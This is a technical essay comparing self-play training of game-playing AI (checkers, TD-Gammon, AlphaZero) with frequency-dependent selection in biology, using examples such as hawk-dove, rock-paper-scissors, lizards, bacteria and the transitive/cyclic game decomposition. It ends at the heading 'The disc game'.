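# Self-play, league training and autocurricula compared with frequency-dependent selection

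## Training by competition, and four things that "target" can mean

In self-play, an AI system learns a game by playing against itself or earlier versions of itself. This method has produced very strong programs for backgammon, chess and Go, and later projects such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar applied it to video games. In all of them the opponents improve along with the learner, so a habit that wins games early in training may lose them once the opponents have adapted to it. This resembles frequency-dependent selection in biology, where the success of one type of organism depends on how common the other types are.

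Engineers usually describe training as optimization, meaning that some quantity measures how good the system is and training increases it. This description may not fit when the opponents keep changing. Whether it does depends a good deal on what the "target" of training means, and people use the word for at least four different things.

### Policies, rewards and updates

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The network takes in what the agent observes, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and outputs a probability for each available action. A reward is a number the agent receives from its environment that indicates how well it has done. In a board game, the agent typically receives a single reward at the end, +1 for a win and -1 for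 a loss.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that improves a policy by means of such rewards. The sum of the rewards over one episode, for example one complete game, is the return. Since chance plays a part in the policy and often in the environment too, the same policy will earn different returns on different occasions. Reinforcement learning therefore tries to raise the average, or expected return:

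$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\tau$ for the full record of one episode, and $R(\tau)$ for that episode's return.

An update is one small change to the parameters. The most direct kind is the policy gradient step, which OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of the company's teaching material on policy optimization, derives from scratch. One finds the direction in which $J$ rises most steeply and moves the parameters a short way along it. The trouble is that nobody can compute $J$ exactly, because that would mean playing out every possible episode. But the probability of an episode is a product of two kinds of factor: the probabilities with which the policy chose its actions, and the probabilities with which the environment responded. Only the policy's factors contain $\theta$. When one takes the logarithm and then the gradient, the environment's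 factors drop out, and what remains is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. An average over a batch of played episodes gives an estimate of this. In practice, then, the agent plays some games, and the update makes every action from a won game a little more probable and every action from a lost game a little less. This is crude. A lucky win reinforces the blunders in it as well. Over many games, though, good moves turn up in wins more often than blunders do, and the errors tend to average out.

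### Self-play from checkers to AlphaZero

Such a learner needs a huge number of games, and the easiest opponent to supply is the learner itself. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported a program that could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote it. In one version, the program played as both "Alpha", which adjusted its formula for scoring positions after each move, and "Beta", which kept the same formula for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described a single neural network that picked the moves for both sides in backgammon. The network began with random weights, and at first its games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play. A later version, which also used some hand-designed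 features, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which trained separately on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting from random play and knowing only the rules. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training, and the finished version played a 100-game match against Stockfish without losing a game. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had generated its practice games with the best player so far, which a new network replaced only if it won by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played against its latest version.

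### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

All of these are two-player zero-sum games, in which the scores always add up to zero. Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest interesting example. The table gives the score of the player whose choice is on the left.

| | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | -1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | -1 |
| Scissors | -1 | +1 | 0 |

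A best response is a policy that scores as high as possible against a given opponent. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Rock then scores 0 on average, paper scores +1/4 and scissors scores -1/4, so the best response is to play paper every time. This policy may not be a best response to other opponents. For example, it loses every round to someone who always plays scissors.

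A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player and possibly randomized, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, meaning that no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability 1/3. Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. The opponent then scores an average of $s-p$ by playing rock, $r-s$ by playing paper and $p-r$ by playing scissors. These scores add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero, which happens only when $r=p=s$. If one is positive, the opponent has a reply that wins on average.

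The equilibrium strategy is safe because it cannot lose on average to any opponent, but it isn't the strongest choice against every opponent. Against the rock-heavy opponent it earns 0, while always playing paper earns 1/4. Because the equilibrium strategy is safe, *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) uses it as a substitute for the "best agent" in games that don't have one. In large games it is mostly an ideal, since computing an equilibrium is generally intractable, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024).

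### Four answers to one question

The "target" of AlphaZero's training can naturally mean winning at chess. In this sense, the target is the payoff rule, the fixed rule of a game that turns both sides' play into a score. AlphaZero's rule gives -1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. People set it before training starts, and learning doesn't change it. Samuel's checkers program shows how much this choice matters. The program usually couldn't search as far as the end of the game, so Samuel used a substitute, the advantage in pieces, and fixed by hand that more was better. He noted that with the sign reversed, the same learning procedure would produce a better and better player of "give-away" checkers. He regarded the sign as, in effect, one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

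An engineer who looks at the code may answer differently and point to the training objective, the quantity that a given update serves to raise. In the simplest case this is the expected score against the present opponents. Often it is something less direct. AlphaZero's network has two outputs, a list of move probabilities $p$ and a prediction $v$ of how the game will end, and each update lowers the quantity

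$$l = (z - v)^2 - q^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the actual result, $q$ is the list of move probabilities that the program's look-ahead search arrived at, and the last term keeps the parameters small. (To lower $l$ is to raise its negative, so it counts as an objective in the same sense.) No term here rewards winning as such. The update makes the network better at predicting results and at reproducing the conclusions of its own search, and the search in turn uses the network to find better moves. Both $z$ and $q$ come from games that the network played against itself, so the numbers it has to fit change as it improves. TD-Gammon is similar. Each update moves the estimate for one position toward the estimate for the next, and only at the end of the game does the actual result come in.

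Such a quantity can be badly misleading as a measure of progress. Policy gradient code also minimizes something called a "loss", but OpenAI warns that it has the right gradient only at the current parameters and with fresh data. If one keeps lowering it on an old batch of games, the policy will usually get much worse.

"Target" can also mean the solution the designers hope training will reach. Tesauro describes his as the true expected outcome of each position, given perfect play on both sides. In game theory, that is the outcome under equilibrium play, and a Nash equilibrium is the usual hope in zero-sum games. The updates make no reference to this solution because nobody knows it, and training sometimes fails to reach it. Tesauro warned that in games without dice a self-play learner may see only a narrow range of positions and develop "some horrible strategy" that nevertheless gives consistent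 results against itself. He cited earlier cases in checkers and Go. Such a learner may do very well by its training objective, since its predictions match the games it actually plays, and still play badly. He thought the dice had helped TD-Gammon avoid this problem by repeatedly creating fresh positions.

The remaining meaning of "target" is the goal that the finished policy pursues, if it has one. One could more or less read the goal off Samuel's program, because its scoring formula was a sum of weighted terms and Samuel had put in the most important term by hand. A neural network has no such formula, so one has to infer from its behavior whether it steadily pursues anything. The payoff rule does not determine the goal. Suppose that in all of a checkers player's training games, the side with more captures won. A policy that pursues captures and one that pursues wins would behave alike in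 those games and earn the same rewards, so the training could not have favored either. They would first differ in a position where the winning move is to give up a piece. The policy may also pursue neither, and be a bundle of habits that hardly amounts to having a goal.

### What would make a target fixed

In comparisons of self-play with ordinary optimization, a fixed target is a function of the agent alone that stays the same throughout training and whose value training tends to raise. A payoff rule stays the same, but by itself it is not a function of the agent alone, because it needs two players to give a number. Closeness to a particular equilibrium strategy is an unchanging function of the agent alone, but it is a fixed target only if training brings the agent closer to that strategy. The definition says "tends" to allow for noise, since an update based on a few lucky games may make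 a policy worse.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, with one agent in an environment that does not itself learn, has a fixed target in this sense, even though the data change as the agent learns. A robot learning to walk at first falls over within a meter and collects data about little else. Later it reaches ground it had never seen before. OpenAI's chapter lists this among the differences from standard supervised learning, where a system learns from a fixed collection of examples. In reinforcement learning, the distribution of the data depends on the parameters being trained.

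But the floor, the motors and the reward rule, which are the factors that dropped out of the gradient, do not depend on the parameters. Any particular setting of the robot's parameters has the same expected return whether training reaches it on the first day or the hundredth. The data change during training, but $J$ remains the same function of the policy. The same is true of a game against a frozen opponent, because an opponent whose policy never changes is part of the learner's environment. Against the rock-heavy player above, the learner's expected score is always its probability of playing paper minus its probability of playing scissors, divided by four.

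Samuel seems to have thought of his own program in this way. He described learning as an attempt to find the highest point in a "multidimensional scoring space" with many lower peaks where the program could get stuck. When Alpha had failed to beat Beta a set number of times, usually three, the program set the largest adjustable weight in Alpha's formula to zero to move it off such a peak. Samuel's description suggests a fixed landscape, but Alpha's progress was tested by whether it could beat Beta, and Beta changed every time Alpha won. Zhang and colleagues describe the general difficulty that when several agents learn at once, the environment appears non-stationary to each of them, meaning that it responds differently to the same behavior over time. When the opponent is learning too, is there still one function of the policy that training tends to raise?

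## Frequency-dependent selection in biology

Biologists asked whether selection improves a population long before anyone trained a neural network by self-play. Natural selection spreads the types of organism that leave more offspring, but this need not raise any measure of quality. For many organisms, the most important part of their surroundings is the other members of the population, and these change as selection goes on.

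Selection is frequency-dependent when a type's fitness (in the simplest sense, the rate at which it multiplies) depends on how common the types in the population are. In the negative form, a type does worse as it becomes more common. Many plants, for example, can't mate with plants that carry the same version of a certain gene. A plant with a new version can mate with almost any other, so the new version spreads until it is no longer rare. In the positive form, a type does better as it becomes more common. Predators learn to avoid the usual colors of a poisonous insect, but this doesn't protect an insect with an odd pattern. Some cases fit neither form. In a population that plays rock-paper-scissors, more rock is good for paper and bad for scissors, while rock's own payoff depends only on the balance between the other two.

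Coevolution between two species overlaps with frequency-dependent selection but isn't the same thing. When hosts and parasites coevolve, the success of each type depends on which types of the other species are around, but it need not depend on how common that type is in its own species. A second species can also cause frequency dependence without evolving. Birds that learn to look for the most common color of snail give the rarer colors an advantage, even if the birds don't change genetically.

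Selection by a changing physical environment differs from frequency-dependent selection. A run of cold winters changes which coat of fur is best, but the coats don't affect the winters. In principle, one could work out how well any coat would do each year from a record of the temperatures alone, whereas under frequency dependence one would also need to know what coats the other animals had.

### Two populations worked out

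The standard model is the replicator equation. It describes a very large population whose members meet at random, play a game, and leave offspring of their own type at a rate that the payoff determines. If $x_i$ is the share of type $i$ and $f_i$ its average payoff against the present population, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j$$

A type's share of the population grows if its fitness is above the population average $\bar f$ and shrinks if it is below, regardless of its absolute fitness.

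The hawk-dove game shows what can follow from this. Two animals contest a resource worth $V$. "Hawks" fight until they win or suffer an injury that costs $C$, and "doves" make a show of it but flee from a real fight. Two hawks each win half the time, so on average each gets $(V-C)/2$. Two doves split the resource, again on average. With $V=2$ and $C=4$, the payoffs are:

| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
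|---|---|---|
| Hawk | -1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If a share $h$ of the population are hawks, a hawk gets $2-3h$ on average and a dove gets $1-h$. Hawks therefore do better than doves when $h$ is below one half and worse when it is above. The average payoff is $1-2h^2$. In every contest, one of the two animals gets the same prize, so only injuries can lower the average, and injuries happen only when two hawks meet.

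When 1% of the population are hawks, a hawk gets 1.97, a dove gets 0.99, and the average is just under 1. Because hawks do better, they spread. The average falls to 0.98 at 10% hawks, 0.82 at 30%, and 0.5 as the population approaches half hawks. The average payoff therefore halves, even though the type with the higher payoff is always the one spreading. If the population instead starts with nearly all hawks, the average begins close to -1 and selection raises it to the same 0.5. Selection in this game therefore doesn't consistently raise or lower the average payoff.

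In rock-paper-scissors the average doesn't move at all. Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ now be the shares of the types that always play rock, paper and scissors, instead of one player's probabilities. The average payoffs are the same as before: $s-p$ for rock, $r-s$ for paper and $p-r$ for scissors. The population's average is

$$r(s-p) + p(r-s) + s(p-r) = 0$$

whatever the shares are, since the game is zero-sum. These payoffs are therefore also the growth rates. With shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, rock's growth rate is 0, paper's is 0.25 and scissors' is -0.25. Rock stands still for an instant while paper gains on scissors. Then paper outnumbers scissors, so rock begins to shrink.

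To see where this goes, take the product $rps$. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, and here the sum is

$$(s-p)+(r-s)+(p-r)=0$$

So the product of the three shares stays at its starting value of 1/32. With equal shares it would be 1/27, and with any type extinct it would be 0, so the population can reach neither state. Instead, it moves around a closed loop from half rock to half paper, then to half scissors, and back to half rock. Any function of the shares returns to the same value each time the population completes the loop, so no such function can keep rising in this game.

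The conserved product is a special case of a more general result. In *Disc Game Dynamics*, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) point out that when a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every type, the replicator equation keeps the population at a constant Kullback-Leibler divergence from that equilibrium. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the population changes in separate steps instead of continuously, it drifts away from the equilibrium. In the example above, multiplying each share once by one plus its growth rate gives shares of 0.5, 0.3125 and 0.1875. Their product drops from about 0.0313 to 0.0293, so the population is now on a wider loop.

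The closed loops also require a win to raise fitness by as much as a loss lowers it. If wins have the larger effect, the population spirals in toward equal shares of each type. If losses do, it spirals out until one type or another is close to extinction.

### Lizards and bacteria

According to UC Santa Cruz, the theorists Sewall Wright and John Maynard Smith predicted rock-paper-scissors games in nature in 1968 and 1982, but nobody had found one until 1996. *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (Sinervo and Lively, 1996) applied a game-theoretic model, using estimates from field data, to the side-blotched lizard of western North America. Orange-throated males are aggressive, take over large territories with many females, and beat blue-throated males by force. Blue-throated males beat yellow-throated males by guarding their mates closely. Yellow-throated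 males hold no territory and sneak matings on other males' land, and they beat orange-throated males because a large territory is hard to watch. In the field, the proportions of the three colors cycle about every five years.

Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found that the three colors involve two versions of one stretch of DNA, rather than the three versions of one gene that biologists had modeled for decades. The stretch is next to a gene involved in making pigments, and it differed strongly between the 44 orange and 45 blue males whose genomes they compared. All 44 orange males had two copies of one version, O, while 42 of the 45 blue males had at least one copy of the other, B. Yellow males had no version of their own, and most were genetically like blue males. A male with a B copy probably turns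 yellow if he can't get a territory and blue if he can. Field workers had already seen some yellow males turn blue late in the season, typically when a territory fell vacant.

Fourteen years of field surveys are consistent with the new account. Years with many blue males also tended to have many yellow ones, as expected if the two share a genetic basis, and both became rarer when orange became common. The new account also helps explain how the game has lasted. In simulated populations of 100 lizards, one of the versions disappeared within 1,000 generations in 91% of runs of the three-version model, but in only 3% of runs of a two-version model in which 40% of the males with a B copy became yellow.

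The cycles are weaker evidence for the game than the usual account implies. Some versions of the new model cycle, while others reach a stable state. One version has a cycle of six generations, close to the cycle seen in the field, whereas the old model's cycle took 44. Corl and colleagues also say that the climate, or selection on the females, could contribute to the cycles. It seems well established that each color does well when one particular rival is common and badly when the other is.

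Other examples are rare. The best-known laboratory case is an experiment that Kerr, Riley, Feldman and Bohannan published in 2002, with three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One strain produces colicin, a poison to which it is immune, and kills the second strain, which is sensitive to it. The third strain is resistant to colicin but doesn't produce it. The resistant strain outgrows the producer because making colicin slows growth, and the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance also slows growth.

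The experimenters grew the three strains together in well-mixed flasks, starting each new flask with a sample from the last, and only one strain was left in the end. When they grew the strains on agar plates and preserved the bacteria's spatial arrangement at each transfer, all three survived. The strains had the same competitive relationships in both cases, but on the plates a strain could lose ground in one place while gaining it in another, so local losses didn't eliminate it.

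The flask, where bacteria meet at random, is the setup closer to the replicator equation, but its population did not cycle forever. The equation's closed loops require exactly balanced payoffs and a population so large that chance has no effect, and there is no reason to expect living bacteria to meet either requirement.

### Rare mutants and stable strategies

The replicator equation only changes the frequencies of types already present. Studying evolution over the longer run requires adding new types, which normally start out rare. Invasion fitness is the growth rate of such a rare mutant in a population of an established type, the resident. Because the mutant is rare, the conditions it lives in depend almost entirely on the resident. In the games above, a mutant's invasion fitness is what it earns against residents minus what residents earn against each other. A hawk among doves gets 2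 where the doves get 1, and a dove among hawks gets 0 where the hawks get -1, so each has an invasion fitness of 1.

An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that no rare mutant can invade once everybody has it. Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973 to explain why animals with dangerous weapons so often settle conflicts by display. Write $u(A,B)$ for what strategy $A$ earns against strategy $B$. Then $S$ is an ESS if, for every other strategy $T$, either

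$$u(S,S) > u(T,S)$$

or

$$u(S,S) = u(T,S) \quad\text{and}\quad u(S,T) > u(T,T)$$

A strategy is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if any rare mutant either does worse than residents do against residents, or does equally well against residents but worse than residents do against mutants. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium strategy, because no alternative does better against it than it does against itself, but some Nash equilibrium strategies are not ESSs.

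An animal can play hawk on some occasions and dove on others. In the hawk-dove game with the numbers above, playing each half the time is an ESS. Every strategy earns 0.5 against a population that does this, so the second ESS condition determines whether the population is stable. If a mutant plays hawk with probability $q$, the resident's payoff against the mutant exceeds the mutant's payoff against itself by $2(q-\tfrac12)^2$, which is positive for every $q$ other than one half.

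In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time is the Nash equilibrium but not an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). This mix earns 0 against any mutant, and the mutant also earns 0 against itself, so selection does not remove the mutant. Selection also does not pull the circling population toward the equilibrium.

A population may never reach an ESS, even if one exists. In *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) describe a general way to find one. They first find the trait with the highest growth rate in each possible environment, and then the environment that a population with each trait would create. Next, they look for a trait that grows fastest in the environment created by a population that has it. Finally, they check that a sequence of successful mutants can lead to that trait from a reasonably wide range of starting points. The usual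 definition of an ESS leaves out this last step, and they complain that it should have been included from the start.

### When selection does climb a fixed function

Nowak and Sigmund argued in 2004 that a population changes its fitness landscape as it evolves. Each place on this landscape is a possible genetic makeup, and the height of the ground is its fitness. They objected that the popular picture of evolution as a population walking uphill leaves out half of what happens, because it ignores these changes to the landscape. For example, growing tall helps a tree get light if the trees around it are short, but once they are all tall, the same height brings no advantage and each tree still has to grow the extra wood. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues take up this objection and conclude that evolution "is not, generically, optimization".

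The objection is right as far as it goes, but a landscape that moves may still have the same peak. Metz and colleagues worked out exactly when this is so. They write fitness as $\rho(X,E)$, the long-run growth rate of a type $X$ in an environment $E$, where $E$ covers everything outside the individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including other members of its species. An optimization principle is then a function $\psi$ of the type alone that evolution maximizes, whatever limits there may be on which types are possible. This is very nearly what a fixed target is in training. They proved that such a function exists if and only if one can write

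$$\operatorname{sign}\rho(X,E) = \operatorname{sign}\alpha(\psi(X),E)$$

where $\alpha$ is some function that increases with $\psi(X)$. Put less formally, one number has to sum up each type, and each environment has to act like a pass mark on that single scale. Types above the mark grow and types below it shrink. The environment may move the mark up or down, but it may not change the order of the types. Only environments that the evolving population can itself produce count.

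One of their examples is a population of birds that compete for nest sites. Suppose there are 100 sites, each nesting bird raises 3 young, and half of all birds survive the winter. (The model ignores sex.) In spring, the 200 survivors compete at random for the sites, and the losers disappear. Each nesting bird leaves on average $4 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 1$ nesting bird the next year, counting itself, so the population is steady. A mutant that raises 4 young leaves $5 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 1.25$ and spreads. When it has taken over, 250 survivors compete for the sites, the chance of getting one has dropped from 50% to 40%, and each nesting bird again leaves one on average.

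The birds' growth rate has returned to its original value, and their surroundings have become worse. But selection has raised the number of young per nest, and will raise it again if a better mutant appears. The birds affect one another only through the chance of getting a nest, which multiplies the success of every type by the same factor, so a bird that raises more young has the advantage however strong the competition is.

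Metz and colleagues showed that whenever evolution maximizes a function of the type, it also minimizes some measure of the quality of the environment. They call this a "Verelendungs principle", after the German word for impoverishment. For example, when algae compete for a single nutrient in a laboratory tank, the type that can survive on the lowest concentration wins, and it reduces the nutrient to a level at which the others starve. Early experiments confirmed this.

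The theory also provides a test that needs only invasion fitness. If there is an optimization principle, two rules must hold. The first is that if $Y$ can invade $X$, then $X$ can't invade $Y$. The second is that if $Y$ can invade $X$ and $Z$ can invade $Y$, then $Z$ can invade $X$. Hawk-dove breaks the first rule, since hawks and doves can invade each other. Rock-paper-scissors obeys the first rule but breaks the second, since paper can invade rock and scissors can invade paper, but scissors can't invade rock. Neither game therefore has a function of the type alone that evolution maximizes. Evolution still settles down in hawk-dove, though not in rock-paper-scissors, so settling down doesn't prove that anything was being maximized.

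It is hard to say how often real populations pass the test. Metz and colleagues call an optimization principle "a rather special property", and they suspect that it turns up so often in published models because of how biologists build them. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) likewise report that, according to several recent works, evolution only rarely optimizes. Neither claim rests on a count of actual species. But given the theorem, anyone who says that selection maximizes a certain quantity has to show that the organisms influence one another in an unusually simple way.

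### Fisher's theorem and organisms as maximizers

In the hawk-dove example, the population's average payoff falls by half. This appears to conflict with Ronald Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Because a variance can't be negative, the theorem seems to guarantee that fitness never falls.

The replicator equation shows how both can be true. The average payoff changes for two reasons: the shares change, and so do the payoffs. In symbols,

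$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = \sum_i x_i\,(f_i-\bar f)^2 + \sum_i x_i \frac{df_i}{dt}$$

The sum with the squares is the variance of the payoffs, and it comes from better-scoring types replacing worse-scoring ones. The other sum is the effect of the changing population on each type's payoff. If the payoffs are constant, this sum is zero and the average payoff can only rise. In the hawk-dove population with 10% hawks, the variance raises the average by 0.058 per unit of time, but the spread of hawks reduces the payoffs of both hawks and doves, which lowers the average by 0.086. The average therefore falls at a rate of about 0.029.

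Price argued in 1972 that Fisher meant only the gain in fitness due to selection. On this reading, Fisher counted changes in the makeup of the population as changes in the environment, and his theorem describes what selection would do if the environment stayed as it is at this moment. That makes the theorem correct and preserves the idea that selection always pushes toward something better, but only as measured by current payoffs. The theorem applies again after the payoffs change, so successive gains need not produce any lasting improvement.

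Alan Grafen defends the idea that individual organisms maximize fitness, not the idea that averages are maximized. Biologists who study behavior routinely assume that an animal acts as if it were trying to maximize its fitness, and the assumption has served them well. Grafen's "formal Darwinism" project aims to justify it with theorems that link the equations for gene frequencies to the mathematics of optimization. Roughly, every organism is doing the best it can if and only if selection changes no gene frequencies and no possible alternative would spread.

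In a 2014 article on this program, the philosopher Samir Okasha and Cédric Paternotte argued that the links are sound but don't show what biologists want them to show, which is that selection will lead to well-adapted behavior. The links hold even when genetic or developmental constraints keep organisms far from such behavior. Okasha and Paternotte also treated it as an open question whether the results extend to games, where the best action depends on what others do.

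For games, the maximizing description seems to be true at an ESS and of limited use elsewhere. When half the population plays hawk, every animal gets 0.5 and could get no more by switching, so each is maximizing its payoff given what the others do. An observer could predict this population's behavior quite well by assuming that the animals were maximizers. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) makes a good argument, for population biology in general, for using such models whether or not selection usually produces optimal traits. But the observer would first have to know how many hawks there were, since the choice that maximizes an animal's payoff depends on that. The assumption would also mislead someone observing the rock-paper-scissors population at almost any time. When half the population plays rock, for example, the best choice is paper, but only a quarter of the population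 plays it.

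## An objective defined relative to the opponent

In the rock-paper-scissors population, no function of the shares could keep rising. To ask the same question about self-play, one needs a description of games in which the players are whole agents instead of single moves. Balduzzi and colleagues provide one. They treat a game as a function $\phi$ that takes two agents, $v$ and $w$, each represented by its list of parameters, and returns a number for how well $v$ does against $w$. A positive number is a win for $v$, a negative one is a loss, and zero is a tie. The game has to be zero-sum and give both sides the same role, so swapping the agents reverses the sign:

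$$\phi(v,w) = -\phi(w,v)$$

A functional-form game assigns each pair of agents, $v$ and $w$, a number that measures how well $v$ does against $w$. The number could be $v$'s probability of winning minus one half, or the natural logarithm of its odds of winning. If $v$ wins 75% of its games against $w$, the score is 0.25 on the first scale and about 1.1 on the second.

The function $\phi$ depends on the agents' design as well as on the rules. Two teams that train different kinds of network to play chess have the same payoff rule but different functions $\phi$, because different agents are available to them.

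### A new opponent, a new objective

If the opponent $w$ stays fixed, $\phi(v,w)$ is a function of $v$ alone, and training can optimize it like any other objective. But each opponent gives a different function, which is maximized by the best response to that opponent. In self-play the opponent is the current version of the learner, so every update also changes the objective. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore describe self-play as working through a sequence of objectives, none of them specified in advance.

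An agent's score against an exact copy of itself, $\phi(v,v)$, depends on $v$ alone, but it can't be the objective that self-play improves. Setting $w=v$ in the equation above gives $\phi(v,v)=-\phi(v,v)$, so this score is zero for every agent, whatever its skill. For the same reason, a program's win rate against itself doesn't measure its progress.

What self-play does follow is the slope of $\phi$ in its first argument, with the opponent held still:

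$$F(x) = \nabla_v\,\phi(v,x)\Big|_{v=x}$$

The slope in the second argument is exactly the opposite, since the two slopes must add up to zero. Any small change that would help the learner against its copy would help the copy just as much if the copy made the same change. The update leaves out this second effect without any special programming, because the policy gradient formula treats everything except the learner's own choices as part of the environment. This includes the opponent's choices, even when the opponent is the same network.

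Lechon-Alonso and colleagues point out that adaptive dynamics, a standard model in biology, has nearly the same form. In one version, a population consists almost entirely of one type, which slightly different mutants occasionally replace. The population's traits then move along $F$, adjusted for which mutations are likely to occur.

### Transitive games

In some games the change of opponent does no harm. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if there is a rating $f$ such that

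$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

Changing the opponent then changes only the constant that is subtracted. The gradient with respect to $v$ is $\nabla f(v)$ for every opponent, so $F(x)=\nabla f(x)$, and self-play is ordinary gradient ascent on the fixed rating $f$. Gains from successive updates add up, so if the second version beats the first by 0.3 and the third beats the second by 0.2, the third beats the first by 0.5.

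It may seem odd to use self-play here at all, since any opponent would do, even a very weak one. The reason is that real scores level off. In Elo's rating system for chess, the probability that $v$ beats $w$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(f(v)-f(w))}}$$

with $\alpha$ a positive constant. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game monotonic if the score is an increasing function of the rating difference, as it is here. The best direction for the learner is still $\nabla f$, but the slope is now proportional to $P(1-P)$. This is 0.25 between equals and about 0.01 when the learner wins 99% of its games, so training against such a weak opponent gives a signal about 25 times smaller. Self-play keeps the opponent close to the learner's own level, where the signal is strongest. The opponent changes all the time, and the target remains the same.

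(If one measures the same game by the log odds instead of the probability, the score is just $\alpha$ times the rating difference, and the game is transitive in the strict sense. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) leaves the choice of scale open for this kind of reason, since the right measure of advantage may depend on the setting.)

Lechon-Alonso and colleagues prove a converse. Suppose the slope in $v$ is the same for every opponent and a continuous path connects any two agents. Pick a reference agent $x_0$ and let $f(v)$ be the total gain along a path from $x_0$ to $v$. Because the slope doesn't depend on the opponent, $\phi(v,w)-\phi(x_0,w)=f(v)$ for every $w$. Since $\phi(w,w)=0$, setting $v=w$ gives $-\phi(x_0,w)=f(w)$. Substituting this into the first equation gives $\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)$, so the game is transitive. They conclude that only an extremely limited set of games has slopes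 that don't depend on the opponent.

Many people use "transitive" in a looser sense, to mean only that there are no cycles, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a family of three-player games that are transitive in this sense but whose players Elo ranks in the wrong order. Suppose A beats both B and C in 51% of games, while B beats C in 99%. The correct order is A, B, C. But B wins 74% of its games on average and A only 51%, so Elo rates B above A and wrongly predicts that B will beat A. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives a four-player example of the same problem and restores the correct order by transforming the win probabilities before computing the ratings.

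The looser sense is enough for a fixed target to exist, at least when the number of possible agents is finite. If A gets three points, B two and C one, the points rise along any sequence of agents in which each beats the one before. The condition that Metz and colleagues found for evolution likewise concerns only the order of the types, not how much one outdoes another.

### Cyclic games and the decomposition theorem

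At the other extreme are games in which no agent is better than any other on average. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game cyclic if

$$\int \phi(v,w)\,dw = 0 \quad\text{for every } v$$

where the integral is an average over all possible opponents, with weights that the analyst chooses. Wins against some agents then always come with losses against others. Rock-paper-scissors is cyclic if the three options have equal weight.

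Their decomposition theorem states that every functional-form game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. The proof is short. Let the rating $f(v)$ be $v$'s average score against all opponents. The rating differences form a transitive game, and what remains is

$$\psi(v,w) = \phi(v,w) - f(v) + f(w)$$

The first term's average over all opponents $w$ is $f(v)$, which cancels the second term. The average of $f$ is zero, because each game adds as much to one agent's total as it takes from another's. So $\psi$ averages zero for every $v$, which makes it cyclic. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) extends the split to all two-player games, including those where the players have different roles or partly shared interests. The transitive part is then one function of the first player's strategy plus another function of the second player's.

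The rating $f$ is an average over a particular set of opponents and can change with their weights, so the theorem does not show that every game contains some real strength plus some cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, if rock has a weight of one half and paper and scissors a quarter each, the ratings are 0 for rock, 1/4 for paper and -1/4 for scissors. These equal the growth rates in a population with those shares. Paper has the highest rating and scissors the lowest, yet scissors always beats paper.

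The cyclic part can be just as misleading. In the three-player game above, the scores on the scale of probability minus one half are 0.01 for A against B, 0.01 for A against C and 0.49 for B against C. With equal weights the ratings come to about 0.007, 0.160 and -0.167, and the game splits up like this:

| | Actual score | Rating difference | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.01 | -0.153 | 0.163 |
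| B against C | 0.49 | 0.327 | 0.163 |
| C against A | -0.01 | -0.173 | 0.163 |

The remainder is a perfect game of rock-paper-scissors, although the actual game has no cycle. The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the actual scores, so the ratings account for two thirds of the variation and the cyclic part for one third. (This uses the ordinary inner product, the average of $\phi\psi$ over all pairs of agents. The inner product printed in the appendix to Balduzzi and colleagues' paper is zero for any two games, so it can't measure anything, but the theorem doesn't need it.) A large cyclic part is therefore a reason to look for cycles, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

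### The disc game

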